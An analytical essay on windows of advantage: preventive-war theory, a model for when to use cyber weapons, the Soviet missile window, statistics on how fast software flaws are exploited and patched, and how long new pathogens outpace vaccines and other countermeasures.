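A state has reason to act quickly when its advantage will soon disappear. In *Military Power and the Causes of War*, his notes for an MIT course, Stephen Van Evera distinguishes two incentives of this kind. With a first-move advantage, whoever strikes first gains, so both sides want to go first. A window gives mainly the side whose relative power is about to fall a reason to strike, while the rising side would rather wait. A state with a new weapon that its rivals will soon match is declining in this sense, even though it is ahead.

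Van Evera argues that a declining state prefers to fight now if it expects war eventually, or at least worries less about provoking a fight. He also argues that it distrusts any settlement, because the rising state may break its promises once it is strong enough, and that it cuts diplomacy short, which leaves less time to find a bargain or to notice that the other side is serious. His example of diplomacy cut short is the Soviet Union's brief negotiations with Finland in 1939.

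He then says that windows are "common in perception, rare in reality", and quotes Bismarck's description of preventive war as suicide from fear of death. Van Evera goes further in *Causes of War* and blames many modern wars on such mistaken beliefs. If he is right, we can't judge how dangerous an advantage is by measuring how long it lasts, because leaders act on how long they think it will last. The American invasion of Iraq in 2003 was meant to forestall weapons of mass destruction, but the invaders found no such arsenal.

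*Putin's Preventive War* applies the argument to Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. It suggests that Putin probably saw a brief chance to stop a shift in power against Russia. A version on the website Russia Matters cites Western military cooperation with Ukraine, which was making a later war harder for Russia, but acknowledges that the theory cannot explain exactly when a war begins.

Studying only wars can show that some began during windows of advantage, but not how often such windows lead to war. That requires also counting the windows that passed without war. Richard Ned Lebow's *Windows of opportunity* (1984) asks whether states attack during such windows and concludes that they largely don't. Germany is the best-known example. It did not attack France in 1905, even though France could expect little help from its main ally, Russia, which had just lost a war to Japan and was in the middle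 of a revolution. Germany went to war in 1914, when its position was worse.

Lebow's test is incomplete, however, because he looked mainly at moments when the balance favoured one side, and a favourable balance is a weaker motive for war than the fear of losing it. By 1914 German generals were alarmed at how fast Russia was rearming, so the same history can support Van Evera. But even frightened states usually have other options. According to Military Strategy Magazine, declining states have in most cases responded to a rising rival with some form of counterbalancing, such as buying weapons or conscripting more soldiers, to close the window themselves. Windows do seem to push states towards war, but only weakly, and the effect is probably strongest where leaders already think war is coming.

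### When to use a weapon that works only once

The owner of a secret weapon must choose between using it today and saving it at the risk of losing it. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) models this choice for a cyber weapon that depends on a flaw in the target's computers. The weapon's stealth, $S$, is the chance that it will still work next year if its owner uses it now. Its persistence, $P$, is the chance that it will still work next year if its owner holds it back.

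The owner knows what is at stake this year but only the odds for later years, so the best policy is to pick a threshold and use the weapon whenever the stakes reach it. If the stakes reach the threshold with probability $q$ in any year, and average $G$ when they do, the weapon's expected value is

$$V = \frac{qG}{(1 - wP) + qw(P - S)},$$

where $w$ discounts the future (0.9 means that a gain next year is worth 90% of the same gain today).

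Suppose a die roll sets the stakes each year, from 1 to 6, with persistence $P = 0.8$ and stealth $S = 0.4$. An owner who uses the weapon every year has $q = 1$ and $G = 3.5$, which gives a value of 5.47. One who waits for a 6 gets only 2.94, because the flaw will probably disappear first. The best policy is to act on a 3 or higher, which gives $q = 2/3$, $G = 4.5$ and a value of 5.77. If persistence drops to 0.3 and stealth to 0.15, the owner should use the weapon at once whatever the stakes. If persistence rises to 1 and stealth to 0.5, the owner should wait for a 4 or higher.

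An owner therefore has more reason to save a weapon that keeps well, and more reason to use one often if it survives its own use. Rare, very large stakes also favour waiting. If the six outcomes are instead worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the owner in the first example should wait for a 4 rather than a 3.

Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, fits the model well. Its persistence was poor because it relied on four zero-days at once. If each had an 80% chance of lasting another year, independently of the others, the chance of all four lasting would be only 41%. Its designers put great effort into stealth, and the worm escaped detection for 17 months. The stakes were high because delaying Iran's programme was worth most before Iran could build a bomb. All three factors favoured early use. The worm temporarily disabled about 1,000 of 5,000 centrifuges,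 and Axelrod and Iliev estimated the delay at roughly six months.

They think China used an advantage too soon in 2010. It controlled 97% of the world's exports of rare earths, which electronics makers need, and it cut them off while Japan was holding the captain of a Chinese trawler. Japan released him within three days. But Japan, the United States and others then invested in other sources, and China lost a means of pressure that might have lasted for years if it had gone unused. Britain, by contrast, had its radar-jamming foil ready in 1942 but held it back for over a year, largely because Germany could copy it as soon as the first strips reached the ground.

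The model is easier to apply after the event than before it. According to a post on a University of Kent blog, users have to guess some probabilities and measure things that nobody can measure. Chinese espionage went on at fairly low stakes, and Axelrod and Iliev suggest that China may have expected either low persistence or high stealth. Because the model can explain the espionage either way, the case doesn't test it. The model also leaves out the opponent's choices, although an owner who fears being hit first has less reason to wait.

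Still, the model implies that a quiet period is poor evidence of safety, since an attacker may be saving its best weapon for a crisis. It also implies that when more people search for flaws, persistence falls, so owners use their weapons sooner. In the die example, cutting persistence from 0.8 to 0.3 makes immediate use the best policy but lowers the weapon's value from 5.77 to 4.05. The defender is better off overall but may see more attacks at first. Attackers also have reason to wait only if the stakes vary, and Axelrod and Iliev expect criminals, and terrorists who simply want to cause harm, to strike as soon as they can.

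### The missile window that may not have existed

Around 1980 many American strategists believed that the Soviet Union was about to gain a temporary advantage. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) recounts a common claim that the Soviets would soon be able to destroy about 90% of America's land-based long-range missiles by firing 210 of their own 1,400. This "window of vulnerability" would open in the early 1980s and close when new American missiles arrived in the middle or late 1980s. *Soviet Vulnerabilities* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1981) reports that Henry Kissinger put the dangerous period at five to seven years. The article added that no one could cite a Soviet authority in support of the idea.

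The forecast depended heavily on accuracy, because American missiles sat in hardened silos that only a near miss would destroy. Engineers measure accuracy by the radius $c$ of the circle in which half the warheads land. If a warhead destroys any silo within a distance $r$, its chance of success is

$$1 - 0.5^{(r/c)^2}.$$

American intelligence put $c$ at 220 to 280 metres for the improved Soviet missiles, and in 1981 estimated that two warheads per silo would destroy 75 to 80% of the silos. Soviet flight-test records that Podvig found in the archives showed about 400 metres. Changing only $c$ in the formula, from 250 to 400 metres, cuts the share destroyed to about 45%. In Podvig's own calculation, which also corrects for the size and make-up of the Soviet force, the Soviet Union barely reached the feared capability in 1991. He concludes that it never had the means for a successful first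 strike and probably never sought them.

Nobody in Washington had those records in 1983, when a commission under Brent Scowcroft reviewed the problem for President Reagan. The Report of the President's Commission on Strategic Forces (1983) accepted that the Soviets could probably destroy almost all of the 1,047 American silos, but disputed what they could gain by it. The United States also had submarines at sea and bombers on alert, and the Soviets would have trouble timing an attack on both the silos and the bomber bases. Missiles fired from Soviet submarines near the coast would reach the bomber bases well before land-based missiles could reach the silos. If the Soviets launched both together, the United States would have more than a quarter of an hour after the first explosions to fire the missiles in its silos. If they delayed the submarines' missiles so that everything landed at once,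 most of the alert bombers would already have taken off.

The commission still called the imbalance destabilising and expected silos to become harder to protect by the end of the century, so *Notes and Comment* (*The New Yorker*, 1983) overstated in saying that it had "simply erased" the window. The commission recommended a small new missile for the long term and the large MX missile for the time being. Reagan endorsed the plan on 19 April, with 100 MX missiles to go into existing silos. This did nothing to protect the silos that had caused the alarm, but the commission hoped the missiles would help to deter Soviet attacks and bring Moscow to an arms agreement.

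Nearly all the former Soviet officials interviewed in the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* said they had believed the United States was preparing a first strike. Each side was arming against an attack that the other seems not to have planned. This is close to what Van Evera describes, except that neither side attacked.

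The United States was the only nuclear power until 1949 and stayed well ahead for years afterwards. It used the bomb twice against Japan but never against the Soviet Union. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) argues that no American president who faced a real prospect of nuclear war believed that dominance was achievable or safe.

These nuclear cases bear most directly on catastrophic risk, because most advantages in war have never threatened a whole society. Germany gained a few kilometres with chlorine, and Egypt gained a foothold with the Sagger. Very few states have held an advantage that could have destroyed a country, so the restraint their leaders showed each time is weak evidence about the next case. Eighty-one years without a nuclear attack are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a constant hazard rate of up to about 3.7% a year.

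## How fast do attackers exploit software flaws, and how fast do defenders close them?

Computer security offers thousands of well-dated windows to study, while military history offers only a few dozen, most of them famous. Researchers usually measure attackers by the time to exploit, which runs from the disclosure of a flaw, or the release of its fix, to the first known attack that uses it. They measure defenders by how long organisations take to install the fix. Nearly all the figures come from companies that sell security products or services. Their sensors and scanners give them the best data, but they also have a commercial reason to publish alarming numbers.

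### How soon attackers strike

The best-known data on mean time to exploit comes from Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm. The mean was 63 days in 2018, −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026). Help Net Security's earlier article *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* gives 32 days for 2021–2022 and 5 days for 2023.

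The mean can be negative because Mandiant counts from the day the fix came out. If attackers start using a flaw 20 days before the software's maker releases a fix, that flaw counts as −20 in the mean. An operator who installs every update immediately would still be exposed to attacks on that flaw for 20 days.

The 2025 mean doesn't by itself show that exploitation is "routinely occurring before a patch is even released", as Kutscher (2026) concludes in *M-Trends 2026*. If attackers first used nine flaws 10 days after the fix and a tenth 160 days before it, the mean would be −7 days, even though most of the exploitation began after the fix. Mandiant's breakdown for 2023 supports the claim better, since 97 of the 138 exploited flaws it analysed that year were zero-days.

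The mean can also fall because zero-days make up a larger share of exploited flaws, even if no attacker gets faster. Information Security Buzz reports that zero-days made up 62% of the exploited flaws in Mandiant's data in 2021–2022 and 70% in 2023. If attackers always exploited zero-days 20 days before the fix and n-days 60 days after it, that change would lower the mean from about 10 days to 4, and a zero-day share of 80% would lower it to −4. Attackers were also exploiting n-days sooner, so the decline probably has both causes.

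The underlying dates are rough. According to CPO Magazine's *Mandiant*, companies often don't disclose when the first attack happened, or give only the month or quarter. A date known only to the quarter can easily be off by a month, a large error when the average is a week. Mandiant regards its figures as conservative because undetected attacks would lower the true average.

VulnCheck, which sells data on exploited flaws, reports less dramatic figures. It counts from the day a flaw's entry appears in the CVE list, the public catalogue of software flaws. *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) found 884 flaws for which evidence of attacks first emerged in 2025. Attackers had used about 29% of them on or before the day of publication, up from 23.6% in 2024. Six months later, *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reported that this share fell from 28.93% in 2025 to 23.43% in the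 first half of 2026, when evidence of attacks emerged for another 495 flaws. But the median time from publication to known exploitation also fell, from 120 days to 80.

Attackers exploited flaws before publication less often, but the typical exploited flaw came under attack sooner. Both can be true because the median depends on the flaws in the middle of the list. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, close to the corresponding counts of 196 for 2024 and 194 for 2025. The median must therefore have fallen mostly because more flaws had their first known attack between one and four months after publication and fewer had it later.

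Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026), from another security vendor, gives much shorter times. It measures the time until CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, adds a flaw to its own list of exploited flaws. The median was 5 days in 2025, down from 8.5 the year before, and the mean was 28.5 days, down from 61. CISA is far more selective than VulnCheck and added only 245 flaws to its list in 2025.

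| Series | Clock starts | Clock stops | Latest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | Release of the fix | First known attack | Mean from −1 day (2024) to about −7 (2025) |
| VulnCheck | Entry in the CVE catalogue | First evidence of attacks | Median from 120 days (2025) to 80 (first half of 2026) |
| Rapid7 | Publication | Entry on CISA's list | Median from 8.5 days (2024) to 5 (2025) |

### Why the figures disagree

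Estimates of how fast attackers exploit flaws disagree partly because they start counting from different events. *PoCEvolve* found that in open-source projects, the fix typically enters the public code about 18 days before the flaw's catalogue entry appears. If attackers strike 5 days after such a fix, the delay is 5 days counted from the fix but −13 days counted from the entry.

A flaw also counts as exploited before publication if somebody notices attacks on it and only then requests a catalogue entry, even if the software's maker disclosed the flaw years ago. VulnCheck published the catalogue entries for 81 of the 884 flaws it counted for 2025, and some of these may be such cases. A rising share of flaws used "on or before publication day" can therefore partly reflect better record-keeping.

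All these series also leave out flaws with no known attacks, which are the great majority. Garrity compares the number of newly exploited flaws in each half-year with the number of newly published ones. The ratio peaked at 2.7% in the second half of 2023 and was 1.4% in the first half of 2026, when published flaws rose 45% from the previous half-year and exploited ones rose 10%. A new flaw will most likely never have a recorded attack, so someone who hears of one today shouldn't expect an attack in 80 days.

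Exploitation of recent flaws looks faster than it is because the slow cases haven't happened yet. Suppose that an unexploited flaw has the same chance of being exploited on any day, whatever year it was published, and that the average delay is two years. Among flaws that researchers have followed for eight years, the median delay for those already exploited would be about 490 days. Among flaws followed for six months, it would be 86 days. A chart arranged by year of publication would show the time to exploit falling sharply even though attackers' behavior hadn't changed.

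VulnCheck's headline median avoids this problem by grouping flaws by the date of the first evidence of exploitation, but this grouping has its own bias. When the number of published flaws jumps, a larger share of the flaws available to attack are new, so the median age at first attack can fall without attackers getting faster. This could explain some of the drop from 120 days to 80. Garrity thinks it is too early to tell how the exploitation of recent flaws will turn out.

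Detection has improved too. In October 2025 VulnCheck began recording attacks on vulnerable machines it had set up for that purpose, and the same year it added a large outside data source, CrowdSec. With more sources, observers detect more attacks and detect them earlier.

The Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks the time to exploit, has several of these problems. Its chart shows the time falling from 2.3 years in 2018 to 1.6 days in 2026, with a forecast of one minute for 2028. Many prominent security specialists have signed the site's call to action. In *Zero Day Clock*, Brian Martin, writing as Jericho, likes the idea of the project but thinks the chart mainly shows a skew in the data. He works on VulnDB, a rival commercial database, and admits that he can hardly prove his case without the site's raw data.

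Martin points out that the site gives two incompatible definitions of its measure, the time from catalogue entry to confirmed exploitation and the time from public disclosure to the availability of an exploit. Catalogue entries can also appear long after disclosure, as with a flaw in the mail program Sendmail that became public in 1983 and has a catalogue number from 1999. A late entry can make an ordinary flaw look like a zero-day, which may be why the site counts 320 zero-days for 2024 and VulnDB only 89. Hardly anyone kept systematic lists of exploited flaws in 2018, so the early part of the chart relies on records that people reconstructed later.

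One version of the method on the Zero Day Clock site stops the clock at the earliest date from any of its sources, including the day someone posted demonstration code on GitHub. The text that Martin quotes excludes such code. The difference matters because about four in five flaws with public exploit code had no recorded attack in Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction Volume 7*, which covers almost 60,000 flaws published from 2017 to 2020. Exploit code existed for 6.5% of the flaws, and 1.3% had both exploit code and recorded attacks.

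The one-minute forecast is weak even if the chart is right. The site fits an exponential decline to its yearly medians, but a steady exponential decline from 2.3 years in 2018 to 1.6 days in 2026 would reach about eight hours in 2028. To reach one minute by then, the decline would have to speed up sharply. The other series mostly fall too, so attackers probably are getting faster, but none of them supports a decline nearly as steep as the Clock's.

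### How long a secret flaw stays secret

Time-to-exploit figures cover only attacks that somebody noticed. The best older evidence on flaws that their finders kept to themselves is *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 study by RAND, an American research institute that doesn't sell security products. The study uses data on 207 exploits, dating from 2002 to 2016, from a private group that RAND treats as a stand-in for a government's own hackers.

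Flaws in this collection took 6.9 years on average to become public. A quarter became public within about a year and a half, and another quarter took more than nine and a half years. In a typical year, outsiders independently found and published 5.7% of the flaws the group held. Building a working exploit took much less time. The group finished more than 70% within 31 days, and RAND's full report gives a median of 22 days.

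An average life of 6.9 years implies, at a constant rate, about an 87% chance that a secret flaw survives another year. That is high persistence in Axelrod and Iliev's model, so the owners of such flaws could often wait for a high-stakes occasion without losing them. The long average life also suggests that Mandiant's mean of −7 days is too close to zero. A group can secretly use a flaw for years before anyone correctly dates the first attack, and any such case would pull the true mean far below −7 days.

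Ablon warns that the results apply only to similar collections. The results also describe skilled people working before AI models could find flaws or build exploits, so neither the 6.9 years nor the 22 days can be relied on today.

### How long fixes take

Defenders have to write a fix, publish it and install it. A determined team can write one within days, as happened with React and ActiveMQ, though Zimbra's fix took more than three weeks. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives software makers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. In 2021 it extended the wait by up to 30 days to give users time to install the fix.

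Publishing a finished fix usually takes a few days at most. Installing it takes far longer, because an organisation has to find the affected machines, test the update, get approval and wait until it can restart systems that people are using.

The usual measure of this last step is the remediation half-life, the time it takes to close half of the known open flaws in a set of systems. Empirical Security's page *Remediation Half‑Life* puts it at 159 days across more than 500 organisations. The company sells this kind of measurement, and the data come from an early volume of the series that Cyentia later continued, so they are considerably older than the page.

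Organisations deal with exploited flaws faster, though they slowed down in 2025. In Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026), which counts only flaws on CISA's list, the median time to fix one completely rose from 32 days to 43, and the share fixed completely fell from 38% to 26%. The typical organisation had 50% more of these flaws to fix than the year before. According to CyberScoop, the patching figures cover more than 13,000 organisations. Verizon, a telecommunications company, also sells security services, but it draws on nearly a hundred outside contributors.

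One of those contributors, the security vendor Qualys, reports a median of only 9 days from detection to closure for flaws on the same list. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, counts each flaw on each machine separately, whereas Verizon's 43 days appears to run until an organisation has removed the flaw everywhere. A company with 100 affected machines might update 60 of them by day 9 and the last one on day 43. The median machine would be safe within 9 days, but an attacker who needs only one vulnerable machine would have 43 days to get in.

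### What averages over closed flaws leave out

Verizon reports that organisations completely fixed only 26% of these flaws, so most have no completion time yet. The median of 43 days probably describes mainly the flaws that organisations finished fixing. Any average that leaves out open flaws has this problem, including the "mean time to remediate" that many security departments report to their managers.

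Suppose a company has 100 flaws, closes the 50 easy ones on day 10 and ignores the rest. Its mean time to remediate is 10 days. If it later closes 10 of the hard ones on day 200, the mean rises to 42 days, so the extra work makes the company look slower even though it is now safer.

Statisticians solved this problem for medical studies, where some patients are still alive when the study ends. Survival analysis keeps each open flaw in the calculation up to the last day on which anybody checked it. If $n_i$ flaws are open and under observation at the start of day $i$, and $d_i$ of them close that day, the Kaplan–Meier estimate of the share still open after day $t$ is

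$$S(t) = \prod_{i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right).$$

A blog post from the Cyentia Institute, a research firm that often works with security vendors, applies this to a sample of 1,000 records, in which 750 flaws had closed and 250 were still open. On the day of discovery, 10 of the 1,000 closed, leaving 99% open. The next day, 27 of the remaining 990 closed, bringing the share still open to 96.3%. Another 23 records end that day with the flaw still open, so they drop out and the following day starts with 940. Of those, 23 closed, bringing the share still open to 93.9%.

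The flaws that closed took a mean of 70 days and a median of 20, but the survival curve shows roughly 36% of flaws still open after three months. Treating the open flaws as if they had closed on the day of their last check raises the mean to 108 days and the median to 24, but this still understates how long those flaws lasted. The sample's true mean can't be calculated because its longest-lived flaws haven't closed. The half-life can be calculated as long as there is enough data for the curve to reach 50%.

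The measures can differ widely even within one study. For flaws that had a fix before exploit code appeared, Cyentia's *Prioritization to Prediction* gives an approximate mean time to remediate of 53 days but a half-life of 97 days. It also gives an area of 0.446 under the first year of the survival curve, so flaws stayed open for an average of about 163 days of that year. This area is the exposure defined earlier, for attackers active from publication day until the end of that year.

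A half-life doesn't show how slowly the last machines get their updates. If flaws closed at a constant rate with a half-life of 9 days, only about 12% would be open after 28 days. In Abbasi's survival curve for 2025, which starts on the day CISA lists a flaw, 35% are still open after 28 days. The curve eventually levels off at around 9%, or some 47 million cases that nobody seems likely to fix soon.

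Abbasi takes up Verizon's suggestion that the data may show a limit on how fast people can patch. He concludes that more staff and better tools won't close the gap, and recommends automated repair, which Qualys sells. But his figures count against a fixed limit. The share of flaws still open after 28 days had fallen to 27% in 2024, and some organisations consistently do better than the curve. The heavier workload is a simpler explanation for the bad results in 2025. Qualys recorded 78% more cases of exploited flaws that year than in 2024, perhaps partly because it scanned more machines. Organisations closed more than ever but still fell behind. Yun and colleagues' queue model gives the same result when flaws arrive faster and patching doesn't keep up.

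### Putting both clocks on one axis

Finding out who is ahead requires measuring attackers and defenders on the same flaws from the same starting day. Kenna Security, which sold software for managing flaws, commissioned the Cyentia Institute to do this. Kenna supplied scans of 13 million devices at nearly 500 organisations, and the security company Fortinet supplied records of attacks from its sensors. Cyentia plotted the share of fixes that organisations had installed by each date alongside the share of all recorded attack activity that had occurred by then.

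For the two years after publication, the line for fixes stayed above the line for attacks. Cyentia calls this an advantage for defenders, but one that is more theoretical than practical. The caution is justified, because attackers can still do a great deal of damage when defenders lead on this chart. If the two lines coincided and both reached 100%, neither side would have an advantage on Cyentia's measure, yet half of all attack attempts would hit a machine that hadn't been fixed, because a random attempt would be as likely to come before a given machine's fix as after it. Defenders need to be well ahead on the chart before most attempts fail.

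Customers install fixes much faster for some software makers than for others. They closed half of their Google and Microsoft flaws in about 22 days, but needed around 900 days for Linux and SAP. Fixes stayed ahead of attacks in all 24 months for Google and Microsoft products, but in only 3 months for Siemens and WordPress. The speed of attacks varied much less between makers, so most of the difference in who was ahead came from how fast defenders installed fixes. Cyentia attributes much of the speed of the fastest fixes to automatic updates and careful coordination between makers and the people who report flaws.

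The study found that when exploit code became public before a fix existed, attack activity came 98 days earlier on average (median 90 days) than when the fix came first. The previous volume had put the difference at 47 days. Cyentia advises readers not to focus on the exact number, because the gap between the two attack curves keeps widening and a longer study would produce a larger one.

Cyentia found no sign that releasing exploit code early helps defenders by putting pressure on them to act, as some security researchers argue it does. The half-life of the flaws was 112 days when exploit code came first and 97 days when the fix came first. Cyentia also found evidence against the idea that attacks only seem to start earlier because the code helps security companies write detection rules sooner. Detection rules tended to appear later when exploit code preceded the fix, and less than 0.2%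 of all recorded attack activity fell on the first day that a rule was in use.

Cyentia goes too far in saying that it ruled out every other explanation. Flaws that are easy to exploit attract both early code and early attacks, and researchers sometimes publish code because attacks have already begun. Either could explain part of the 98 days. Cyentia also found that exploited flaws with public code saw nearly 15 times as much attack activity as those without, but part of that difference could arise because people write code for the flaws that matter most. Early release probably helps attackers, but it is unclear by how much.

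### How many machines are still open when attacks begin

The half-life gives a quick estimate of how many machines attackers will find unprotected. If flaws close at a constant rate with a half-life of $h$ days, the share still open after $t$ days is $2^{-t/h}$. With a half-life of 150 days, roughly Empirical Security's figure, and VulnCheck's median of 80 days to the first known attack,

$$2^{-80/150} \approx 0.69,$$

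so about 69% of flaws are still open when attacks begin. At the 2025 median of 120 days, the share would be 57%. Defenders would have to cut their half-life from 150 days to 100 to make up for those 40 days.

This estimate is probably too pessimistic for flaws that people know are under attack. In Abbasi's figures, 88% of cases were still open when CISA listed the flaw and 35% were open 28 days later, which corresponds to a half-life of about 21 days. That is seven times as fast as in the 150-day example. Some of the difference may come from the kind of software involved, since Microsoft products had a similar half-life in Cyentia's data even without a listing. Until the first attack becomes known, operators also have little reason to treat a flaw as urgent, so the 69% could be about right for the day attacks begin but far too high a month later.

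Half-lives also show where faster patching helps most. The table gives the total exposure for each combination, assuming that a fix comes out the day a flaw is published, that flaws then close at a constant rate, and that attackers stay active after their first attack.

| Exposure, in days per machine (illustrative) | Half-life 150 days | Half-life 75 days | Half-life 21 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attack 120 days after the fix | 124 | 36 | 0.6 |
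| First attack 80 days after the fix | 150 | 52 | 2 |
| First attack 7 days before the fix | 223 | 115 | 37 |

Cutting the half-life from 150 days to 75 removes at least about two thirds of the exposure when attackers arrive late, but only about half when they arrive a week before the fix. An operator who installed every fix instantly would have no exposure in the upper two rows but still 7 days in the bottom one. So if zero-days make up a growing share of attacks, as Mandiant's data suggest, faster patching will still help, but other measures, such as keeping vulnerable machines off the public internet, will matter more. The constant rate is a simplification, and the slow tail in Abbasi's data means the right-hand column is too optimistic.

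### A three-day deadline

The American government has responded by setting much shorter deadlines for a small number of flaws. In Binding Operational Directive 26-04, issued on 10 June 2026, CISA (2026) told civilian federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws rapidly and put off lower-risk ones. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, lists the four criteria: whether the affected system is exposed to the public internet, whether attackers are known to have used the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control it gives them.

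The deadline for fixing a flaw depends on how many of four criteria it meets. If it meets all four, the agency has three days to fix it and must look for signs that someone has already broken in, according to CyberScoop. Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to adopt the new timetable, and FedRAMP has set the same date for cloud providers to adopt matching rules. One reason CISA gave for the change was AI's effect on the number of flaws and the time available to fix them, Inside Privacy reports.

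Three days is far quicker than most organisations manage now. According to Verizon's full report, quoted in IT Brew's *By the numbers*, organisations at their best fix 30–40% of cases of exploited flaws in the first week after detection. But the directive requires this speed only for the most dangerous flaws, and it lets agencies postpone others to make time. Attackers use only a few percent of published flaws, so this trade-off is sensible if agencies can tell early enough which ones will be used.

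But known exploitation is one of the criteria for the three-day rule, so attackers have already started when it applies. If they began a week before the fix came out and CISA listed the flaw on the day of the fix, an agency that patched on the last day allowed would have been open to attack for ten days. It would then also need the check for break-ins, as the React attacks showed.

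## How long does a new pathogen run ahead of countermeasures?

A countermeasure against a disease (a vaccine, drug, test or protective device) reaches people much more slowly than a software fix, which every operator can download the day it is written. Someone has to try the countermeasure on volunteers, manufacture it and deliver it to everyone who needs it. A new pathogen also begins to infect people before anyone knows it exists, so its window of advantage, like that of a zero-day, is longer than the defenders' adaptation lag.

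Researchers produced vaccines against COVID-19 faster than against any other new disease. The table counts days from 10 January 2020, when scientists in China published the virus's genome.

| Step | What happened | Day |
|---|---|---|
| Spread before detection | First known patients fell ill in early December 2019 | about −35 |
| Detection | Wuhan reported a cluster of pneumonia cases | −10 |
| Identification | Scientists published the genome | 0 |
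| Design | Moderna settled the sequence of its vaccine | 3 |
| Testing | First volunteer received Moderna's vaccine | 66 |
| | Moderna and Pfizer began large efficacy trials | 199 |
| | Pfizer announced that its vaccine worked | 304 |
| Manufacture | Companies made doses while the trials were running | before 304 |
| Delivery | First vaccination outside a trial | 333 |
| | More than 90 countries still short of 40% coverage | 721 |

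Designing the vaccine took three days, while testing it in people took 238, or 71% of the time between the genome and the first vaccination. *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022) dates that vaccination to 8 December 2020. An efficacy trial can't be sped up just by working harder, because it ends only when enough participants have caught the disease. Pfizer's trial had about 43,000 participants, and its final analysis rested on 170 cases, 162 of them among people who had received a placebo. It finished in under four months because the virus was spreading fast. In a small or fading outbreak, a trial of the same size could run for years.

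Governments paid companies to make doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, so manufacturing did little to delay the first vaccination. It greatly delayed later ones. More than 90 countries missed the World Health Organization's target of 40% coverage by the end of 2021, according to *Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19* (Barnsley, Olivera Mesa and colleagues, 2024).

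Other countermeasures came sooner. A Berlin laboratory published a test within a week of the genome's release, and in June 2020 British researchers announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, prevented about a third of deaths among patients on ventilators. Hospitals already stocked the drug, so doctors could use it the same day.

### Forty-five years without an HIV vaccine

American doctors described the first cases of AIDS in June 1981. Judging by the genetic diversity of HIV, the virus that causes AIDS, it had by then been spreading among people for about sixty years. French researchers isolated the virus in 1983. A blood test followed in 1985 and the first drug in 1987. Drug combinations that keep most patients alive arrived in 1996.

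In 1984 Margaret Heckler, the American health secretary, hoped to have an HIV vaccine ready for testing in about two years. There is still no effective vaccine. HIV inserts its genes into the DNA of the cells it infects, where the immune system can't find them, and it mutates very quickly. Almost nobody clears the infection naturally, so researchers have almost no examples of successful immunity to copy. The best result from a large trial was about 31% fewer infections, in a Thai trial reported in 2009. A later trial of a similar vaccine in South Africa failed.

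How long countermeasures lagged behind HIV depends on which one you count. A test came two years after the virus was isolated and effective treatment came after 13, but there is still no vaccine. Since 2025, doctors in some countries have been able to offer a twice-yearly injection that prevents nearly all infections, which gives people who can get it much of the protection a vaccine would. HIV spreads slowly, so most societies kept functioning while they waited, but more than 40 million people have died. Societies would not have decades to find an alternative to a vaccine if a pathogen spread as fast as COVID-19 and resisted vaccines as HIV does.

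### Why a month costs more than it does in software

If infections double every $d$ days and nothing slows them, a delay of $t$ days multiplies them by

$$2^{t/d}.$$

If infections double every five days and no other measures slow them, a 30-day delay multiplies infections by 64. In 100 days, infections double 20 times, so 100 infections become about 100 million, half of them in the last five days.

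Exposure in software usually grows linearly with time rather than exponentially. A machine that stays vulnerable for 60 days rather than 30 faces roughly twice as many attempted attacks, unless the attackers themselves multiply, as in Cosandal and colleagues' model. Harm from a pathogen is also more often permanent than harm from a software attack.

No real epidemic follows the formula for long, because people who recover are usually immune for a while and many others stay at home once they hear of deaths nearby. A large outbreak of Ebola caused by the Bundibugyo virus in the Democratic Republic of the Congo had more than 7,200 confirmed cases by 13 September 2026, according to *New research set to strengthen epidemic intelligence and modelling* (2026) from the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development. By 29 November there were 12,366, according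 to Xinhua's *First vaccine targeting Bundibugyo Ebola virus enters efficacy trial in DR Congo* (2026). Five-day doubling would have multiplied the total more than 40,000-fold over those 77 days, but it rose by about 70%, or 67 cases a day. Ebola spreads through contact with body fluids, so it spreads much more slowly than an airborne virus, and a shortage of tests may hide some of the growth. Even so, more than 30 people a day died of it over that period.

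Only the ratio of $t$ to $d$ matters in the formula, so slowing the spread helps as much as speeding up the vaccine. If the vaccine arrives after 50 days instead of 100, the original 100 infections grow to about 100,000. The result is the same if the vaccine still takes 100 days but people's precautions stretch the doubling time from five days to ten. With both changes, infections reach only about 3,200.

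### How many people catch it before anyone notices

Doctors usually notice a new disease when they see too many patients with an illness they can't explain. In January 2020 modellers at Imperial College London estimated that about 1,700 people in Wuhan had fallen ill by 12 January, with a plausible range of roughly 400 to 4,500. Officials had confirmed 41 cases. The range is so wide because the modellers based their estimate on the few infected travellers detected abroad.

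Tests for familiar diseases can mislead doctors. The most common frontline test in the Congo outbreak detects the Zaire virus, a better-known cause of Ebola, but not Bundibugyo. IPPS's *Day 15 of the 100 Days Mission Ebola Clock* (2026) describes a substantial delay in confirming and isolating cases as a result. (IPPS, the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat, tracks the world's progress towards faster countermeasures.)

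A laboratory that sequences all the genetic material in a sample doesn't need to know in advance which pathogen to look for. In *Delay, Detect, Defend*, the biologist Kevin Esvelt (2022) proposes sequencing sewage from major airports and arriving flights this way every day, and raising an alarm over any sequence that becomes exponentially more common. He estimates that covering all 328 American ports of entry would cost less than a billion dollars a year, and that a basic worldwide network might cost tens of millions.

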